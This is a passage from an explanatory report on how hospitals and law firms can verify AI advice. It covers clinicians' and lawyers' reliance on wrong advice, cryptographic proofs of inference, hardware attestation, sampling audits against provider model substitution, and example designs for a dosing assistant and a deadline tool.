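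Many clinicians did not follow the advice, which limits how much it could help patients even if a provider could prove where it came from. The researchers examined 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert. Experts rated about 92% of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' decision to follow or reject the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

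Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as deaths. The results of their own trial appeared almost a year after the last patient joined. Few hospitals could repeat such a trial for each new model, so even people who care only about outcomes usually have to rely on tests with known answers.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

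Human review protects patients only if reviewers notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%.

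Training may not prevent doctors from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with doctors who had learned about AI's limits and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Some of them got advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Patel, in a newsletter on medical AI, reports that these doctors' accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who got advice without errors.

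Better models could make errors harder to catch. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. If 1.2% of doses are wrong, a doctor sees on average 82 correct doses for every wrong one, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

Explanations might help by giving the doctor something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that explanations helped the radiologists find and correct errors.

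Their other results only partly support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time, whether the explanation was detailed or minimal. GPT-4 was also right in 80% of cases instead of 75% when it reasoned step by step, so some of the gain probably came from better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but the researchers found no significant advantage when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. A list of five possible diagnoses did the most harm, with radiologists following a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases.

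Citations can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatologists answered questions, saw an AI tool's answers with their sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also gave up 23 right ones.

The important cases are those where the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong. When doctors thought no citation supported the tool's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

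Chanda and colleagues also found that the tool was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated the question saw a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. This gives doctors a good reason to trust citations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Sources therefore seem more useful than explanations alone, if someone checks that they apply to the patient.

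### How lawyers and their clients respond

There is much less evidence about lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) studied the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts and found that they repeatedly demand careful review, although nobody has systematically measured how often such review catches errors. A lawyer reviewing a document can spot an invented case but has to redo the research to find a missing one. Williams argues that legal institutions without evidence about a tool's reliability turn to training, checklists and approvals. In the New York courts, official approval of a tool means that it is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A law firm could similarly misread a proof of inference as showing that a tool suits its task.

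A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) measured how often chatbots gave wrong verdicts on Indian contract law while stating confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The chatbots often applied rules that lawmakers had already changed.

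People without a lawyer are probably at greater risk. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they are the most likely to ask questions that lead a model into error and the least able to notice the error. Officials can also trust a model too much. According to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), a Turkish enforcement office preferred a model's rent calculation to documents that neither side disputed.

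### Whether a proof would make people less careful

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a cryptographic proof, a hardware attestation or a signed log makes doctors or lawyers more likely to accept wrong advice. In the closest study, *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Each participant had one of four advisers: a human, an AI with no assurance, an AI with a certificate from a well-known testing agency, or an AI described as mathematically proven to function correctly.

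Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed people's trust in the AI adviser or the amount they invested. But people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better than those who got no assurance (an average of 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95), even though they had not learned how it chose investments. A doctor might check a recommended dose less if a proof made them feel better informed without telling them any more about the dose.

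The study can't answer that question, because the money was imaginary, the participants were not professionals and none of them had to spot a wrong recommendation. Tausch and colleagues also describe research from 1999 on a seal that vouched only for an online shop's security and business practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products. A green "verified" mark beside a dose in hospital software is likely to cause the same misunderstanding. People are also more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is hard to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and a proof of inference doesn't make a dose easier to check.

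A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could show doctors the same recommendations, some of them wrong, with or without a notice that a proof had confirmed which model ran. Chanda and colleagues found that doctors who were right at first resisted wrong advice about 65% of the time. Suppose the rate without the notice is 65%, and we count a fall to 50% as serious. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the experiment would need about 170 decisions in each group where a doctor who was right at first received wrong advice, whereas Chanda and colleagues had 48 in total.

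### Accuracy, inspection and the right to reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended the view that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. If a system gets more doses right but cannot explain them, refusing to use it harms patients. The experiments on wrong advice give this view some support, since a convincing explanation can persuade a doctor to accept an error. Williams takes a similar position in law, asking for error rates before more procedures.

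The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in the same year that high-stakes decisions should rely on models whose workings people can inspect, rather than on later explanations of opaque ones. She disputes that inspectable models are generally less accurate, and warns that a person affected by an opaque score may never discover a typing error in the data behind it. The short apixaban program described earlier fits this argument, because it would show the nurse the incorrect weight it had used and it applies the rule as accurately as any language model.

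A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning that will matter for a later patient. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which 21 leading models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing the possibilities early on. The models tended to settle on one illness too soon.

When the opaque system is more accurate than an inspectable one, the choice between them depends largely on facts a hospital can measure. Suppose the opaque system gets 12 doses in 1,000 wrong and doctors follow it without changes, while the inspectable system gets 20 wrong. The inspectable system leads to fewer errors if doctors catch at least nine of the 20 and leave all the correct doses alone. If they also replace 1% of the correct doses with wrong ones, they add about ten errors and would have to catch at least 18 of the 20 for the inspectable system to still come out ahead. The trials give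 no reason to expect doctors to do that well.

Some philosophers hold that people are owed reasons regardless of the error rate. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people need explanations to look after their own interests, by contesting a mistake or changing what they do next. For example, an employee who is told it is too late to sue can object that the dismissal letter arrived ten days after its date, but only if they know that the time limit was counted from that date. The explanation is valuable even if the answer is right, because without it the employee would have to take the answer on trust.

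One objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be its real reason, and a plausible invention does not give people the explanation they are owed. Another is that the doctor or lawyer can supply the reasons. A lawyer who has read the statute can explain the deadline without knowing how the model found it. The second objection seems strong for advice, which the client can ignore or seek from someone else. It is weaker when a court, insurer or public office uses the system to decide a case, because the person affected then needs the actual reasons for that decision, not just a good argument for the same result.

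When an AI recommends a dose, the errors that remain after a doctor's review should matter most. Inspection is worthwhile if it reduces those errors or does not reduce accuracy. An insurer that refuses treatment should still give a reason, even if its error rate is low.

### When experts or courts disagree

Measuring an error rate requires a list of right answers, and experts do not always agree on them. Jiang and colleagues note that there is often more than one defensible way to treat a patient. In the study by Bean and colleagues, three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action. This makes scoring easier but leaves out the cases on which doctors disagree, where advice may be most useful.

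Disagreement between specialists can affect the measured error rate more than statistical uncertainty does. Suppose two specialists each work out the doses for the 1,000 test patients and differ on 30 of them. A model that makes 12 errors by the first specialist's answers could make as many as 42 by the second's, an error rate of 4.2%, which is twice the upper end of the interval calculated earlier.

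One solution is to give partial credit. The Script Concordance Test, used in medical schools, compares a student's judgement with a panel's. Usually, the panel's most popular answer gets full marks and the others get marks in proportion to their support. If six experts choose the reduced dose, three the standard dose and one a different drug, the answers score 1, 0.5 and 0.17. Jiang and colleagues report that language models do worse on such tests than on ordinary exams, and tend to change their estimates too sharply when given new information. But this scoring rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of the panel, which can be wrong.

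A hospital may find it more useful to count an answer as an error only if no expert on the panel would defend it, and to record separately how often the system mentions a serious disagreement. Some disagreements also reflect what patients want. Two patients with the same test results may reasonably make different choices if one mainly fears a stroke and the other a bleed.

A higher court may settle a question on which lower courts disagree, and its ruling may apply to earlier events. Evaluators should therefore judge legal advice by the law as it stood on the day the client received the advice. For a filing deadline, they can accept only a date that is safe under every reading a court has adopted, even if a court later allows more time. No dose of a blood thinner is equally safe, because too high a dose can cause a bleed and too low a dose may not prevent a stroke.

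## Choosing and combining checks for a hospital and a law firm

Each check covers only one or two of the five claims a sceptical reader might want shown, so a hospital or law firm has to combine several. It can choose them by answering five questions in order:

1. Who distrusts whom? A hospital that trusts its provider and fears only outsiders can rely on hardware attestation and the provider's signed log. If it suspects the provider, it needs evidence the provider doesn't control, such as an auditor's rerun, attestation from a server at another company, or a cryptographic proof. If a patient may later suspect the hospital, an outside party should hold the anchored hashes.
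2. How soon does the user need the evidence? A check can prevent harm only if it finishes before someone acts on the advice. Slower checks can still find other people affected by the same fault.
3. What must stay secret, and from whom? Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in a paper on confidential inference, treat protecting the user's data and protecting the model's weights as separate aims. If the weights are secret, the hospital can't rerun the model itself. If the patient's data must stay secret from the provider, the hospital needs attested hardware or its own server, because a proof of inference does not hide the prompt from whoever runs the model.
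4. How long must the evidence last? It should last at least until the deadline for suing. Attestation reports then need outside timestamps, and someone has to keep the weights if a court may want a rerun.
5. Which error would do the most harm? The answer decides what to pay for first.

The last question can change a hospital's priorities. In the earlier example, the genuine model gets 1.2% of doses wrong and a cheaper one gets 6% wrong. If the provider secretly sends 1% of 10,000 daily requests to the cheaper model, about five more patients a day get a wrong dose. The genuine model makes about 119 errors in the other 9,900 answers. Any check that catches one in twenty of those errors prevents more wrong doses than stopping the substitution would.

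### The checks compared

| Check | Claim supported | Delay | Added cost | Who or what must be trusted | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, anchored log | Record unaltered | Microseconds to sign; up to a day to anchor | Very small | Outside party that holds the root | Log omits a request or seals a false entry |
| Deterministic rerun | Stated model ran | Seconds | About a cent per rerun; up to 74% of throughput | Auditor with the weights and case data | Nobody outside has the weights |
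| Hardware attestation | Stated model ran | Little, if the weights stay loaded | About 1–39% of throughput | Chip maker and anyone who can reach the server | Someone extracts a signing key |
| Proof of inference (Sable) | Stated model ran | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 6.4 cents | Cryptography and the source of the commitment | Commitment is to the wrong model |
| Faithfulness tests | Reasoning caused the answer | Done before use | Many repeated runs | Tester's choice of changes | Overlapping reasons look irrelevant |
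| Reading the cited source | Sources support the answer | Minutes | Professional's time | Reader | Reader misses an exception or a later ruling |
| Solver | Rules support the answer | 0.003 seconds | Writing and reviewing the rules | Whoever translated the rules | Translation leaves something out |
| Test on known cases | Right on average | Done before use | Specialists' time | Similarity between test and actual cases | Error rate differs in actual use |
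| Human review | Right for this person | Seconds to minutes | Professional's time | Reviewer's attention | Reviewer accepts wrong advice |

### Auditing a random sample

A hospital doesn't need to prove every answer to find out whether its provider is substituting models. Suppose a share q of the answers came from the wrong model, and a proof always fails for such an answer. The probability that n randomly chosen answers include at least one failure is

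1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 1% and n = 300, the probability of detecting the fraud is about 95%. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 300 proofs work about as well for 300,000 answers as for 10,000. They would cost about $19 at Sable's price. Larger frauds take fewer proofs to find. If 30% of answers came from the wrong model, ten proofs would have a 97% chance of exposing it.

These figures hold only if the provider can't predict which answers the auditor will choose. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* mentions the risk that a provider will serve users a biased model and switch to an unbiased one during an audit. To prevent this, the auditor in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after the answer arrives. The auditor's questions must also look ordinary, because a provider could reroute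 suspicious ones to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. A hospital can avoid inventing questions by choosing among its real requests after the provider has signed the records. It should count a missing proof as a failure, or the provider could blame a server fault whenever the auditor picks a substituted answer.

The auditor needs a larger sample if a single check can miss a wrong model. Guo and colleagues use a check that tolerates the rounding differences of ordinary floating-point software. It detected at least 42% of answers from a substituted model, but as few as 1.3% of answers from the right model run at lower precision. If the provider substitutes the model in 1% of answers, a 42% detection rate means the auditor must check about 710 answers to have a 95% chance of catching it, instead of the 300 needed if the check never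 missed. The provider's normal service slows by no more than about 1%, but checking an audited answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. The prototype ran these checks in Intel's protected hardware, so relying on its results also requires trusting Intel.

Audits based only on the returned text provide even weaker evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* shows that when the promised and substitute models give answers that are hard to tell apart, halving the share of substituted answers roughly quadruples the number of queries needed. An honest provider can also fail an audit because the settings and default instructions it chooses change the text. *API-TAIL* accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for an honest service. If a hospital ran such a test monthly with a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest provider would fail about once a year, so the hospital should investigate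 a failure before acting on it.

Sampling protects patients as a group, but not individually. Suppose a hospital receives 300,000 answers a month, 1% of them from the wrong model, and has 300 proved. The sample will contain about three of the 3,000 affected answers, which is enough to expose the provider. But the chance that any affected patient's answer is checked is 1 in 1,000, and the patient will probably have taken the dose before the check. If the provider alters only one answer, the audit will miss it 99.9% of the time.

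Sampling parts of a single computation has the same weakness. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 1% of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of catching a provider that tampered with 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if it tampered with one. They also argue that a provider caught once loses its customers' trust for good, which should deter routine cheating. That risk would not prevent honest mistakes, and might not deter someone who wants to hide the cause of one death. The hospital should therefore keep every record in a form that allows a later rerun or proof, even if it audits only a few.

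### A dosing assistant that answers in seconds

Suppose a provider runs a closed model on another company's attested cloud. The model finds the patient's age, weight, creatinine level and other medicines in the notes, and a short program approved by the hospital calculates the dose of the blood thinner.

At the start of each session, the hospital's software checks the attestation and compares the model's hash with that of the version the hospital tested. Before showing a dose, the program checks the units and the date of the blood test, compares the patient's weight with the previous measurement and looks for interacting medicines. The screen shows these values beside the dose, and the doctor confirms them. Apart from the doctor's confirmation, these steps add very little to the time the model takes to answer.

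*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which the model suggests an action and a small checked program permits or blocks it. In one hypothetical case, a system reports 95% support for a recommendation, although the drug's label contradicts the system's claim that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range. Koomullil therefore counts evidence against each claim as well as for it. On general-knowledge questions, this method caught every planted contradiction but wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 recommendations a day would have about 640 needless blocks daily, and doctors would soon learn to click past them. The assistant should therefore block only a short list of dangerous contradictions and show the rest as warnings.

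After each answer, the provider's protected software signs the record, and the hospital stores the signed hash immediately. An outside timestamping service receives the root every hour. An independent auditor with a copy of the weights reruns 300 randomly chosen answers a month, plus every answer given to a patient who later had a serious bleed. The reruns work only if the provider runs the model deterministically. They can also catch a provider that used a stolen chip key to forge its attestation reports.

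Doctors don't need signing keys of their own. *MedBeads* (2026) proposes a design for a single hospital in which the records system confirms who the doctor is and signs on the hospital's behalf, using a key kept in a secure hardware module. The software accepts only keys on a list that the hospital manages, which also specifies what each key may sign. The auditor and the hospital should each hold the commitment to the tested model rather than fetch it from the provider when checking an answer. Singapore's privacy regulator advised Singapore General Hospital that no single administrator should have access to both the protected servers and the system that manages the keys, according to *Secure AI Inferencing*, a case study from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator.

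What happens after a failed check depends on which one failed:

- If a patient's weight or test result looks wrong, the assistant shows no dose and asks the doctor to confirm or correct the value.
- If attestation fails, the assistant shuts down and the doctor works out the dose from the prescribing information. The ward should practise this, because, as NVIDIA notes, confidential computing does not protect against attacks that make a service unavailable.
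- If an audited answer doesn't match, the hospital stops deleting records and looks for an innocent cause, such as a driver update. If the wrong model ran, it reruns the affected answers on the tested one and contacts patients whose dose would have been different.

The doctor still decides whether the patient should take a blood thinner at all, whether the recorded values are believable and whether to depart from the rule. A pharmacist approves every change to the dosing program, and a named senior doctor can switch the assistant off without asking the provider.

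### A deadline tool that can wait for minutes

Suppose a law firm asks its tool about 40 filing deadlines a month. If the provider swaps the model for 1% of answers, there is only a 33% chance that at least one of the 40 comes from the wrong model, so checking a sample is of little use. But the firm can afford to have every answer proved. With an open-weight model and a system like Sable, 40 proofs would cost less than $3 a month, and each would be ready in about a minute and a half. The system by Gailly and colleagues proves about 86 tokens a minute for the model Gemma 3 without spreading the work over several machines, so a 500-token answer would take about six minutes, which a lawyer could also wait.

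While the proof runs, the lawyer can do the more important checks. The tool retrieves the current statute, and a solver calculates the deadline under each reading of it that a court has adopted. The lawyer compares the starting date with the dismissal letter and the evidence of delivery, and a colleague counts the days again from the same documents. If the model misread the delivery date, the colleague would probably notice.

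The firm then stores the generation record, the proof, the edition of the statute, the solver's result and the lawyer's choice of starting date in one file, and has the file timestamped in case the client sues.

The firm should hold the keys to the privileged text. According to the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, a firm that runs its own AI tool is directly responsible for encryption, key management and verified deletion when no outside provider manages the storage. If the firm lost the keys, it would lose its defence, so a custodian should keep a second copy. A bar association could have an expert compute the commitment to the right model once and share it with all its members, so no firm has to get it from the tool's vendor.

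Deadlines keep running while a firm investigates a failed check, so the firm should count the days by hand and enter the earliest date that any adopted reading allows. If a proof fails, the firm should also recheck every open case the tool has handled since the last valid proof, starting with the nearest deadline. The Illinois ARDC also recommends that firms write a plan for isolating and rolling back a compromised system, and test before deployment whether they can restore it quickly.

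The lawyer chooses which event starts the period, decides whether to rely on a later date when courts disagree, and explains that risk to the client.

### What hospitals and law firms use now

No hospital or law firm appears to have published an account of using proofs of inference in production. Allen and colleagues describe even the most practical systems as early-stage infrastructure. Hardware attestation is more mature, but organisations mostly use it to keep data private.

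In a proof of concept, Singapore General Hospital sent microscope images to an AI model on protected cloud servers. The hospital's software checked the attestation before releasing the key to the images. IMDA reports that the protection made the analysis about 10% slower and that the set-up cost about 4,000 Singapore dollars a month. The hospital was still deciding whether to extend the project. The privacy regulator found that sending the images to the cloud disclosed personal data, so the hospital's duties under data protection law still applied.

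Germany uses protected computing nationwide. According to gematik, the country's digital health agency, expert reports assess the protected environments in its electronic patient record and prescription services. These services handle records and do not recommend treatment. Edgeless Systems (2026), whose software is part of the patient record system, says a supplier of hospital software already uses its attested AI service for transcription. Edgeless's work on AI agents for government was still at the pilot stage in March 2026.

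In the closest published example to the dosing assistant, a Polish university hospital keeps local control by running medication recommendations on its own servers (InTechHouse, *Production AI for a Regulated Hospital, With Full Data Sovereignty*). The production systems query a validated reference database instead of the language model. By the contractor's measure, 80% of the top suggestions were relevant, above the required 70%. That may be good enough for a list a doctor chooses from, but not for recommending a single dose.

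Other healthcare examples are further from patient care. AWS published a design for running a medical language model on protected servers, but warns that the design is not suitable for production or clinical use. Microsoft describes how the company BeeKeeperAI uses protected computing to help developers build healthcare algorithms on data they cannot see.

There is even less evidence from law firms. A press release on Business Wire describes a pilot in which an unnamed California firm used Phala's attested service to review documents and received attestation reports for audits. The release reports 40% faster review and full compliance with the state bar's confidentiality rules, but these are the vendor's own claims. The pilot did not involve calculating deadlines.

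Some newer services let customers do more of the checking themselves. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that with AMD processors, the customer's software checks the evidence before sending any data, while with Intel processors, a service run by Intel checks it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Until Cohere publishes the code, a law firm's own expert can't read it to check what the approved software does with a client's documents.
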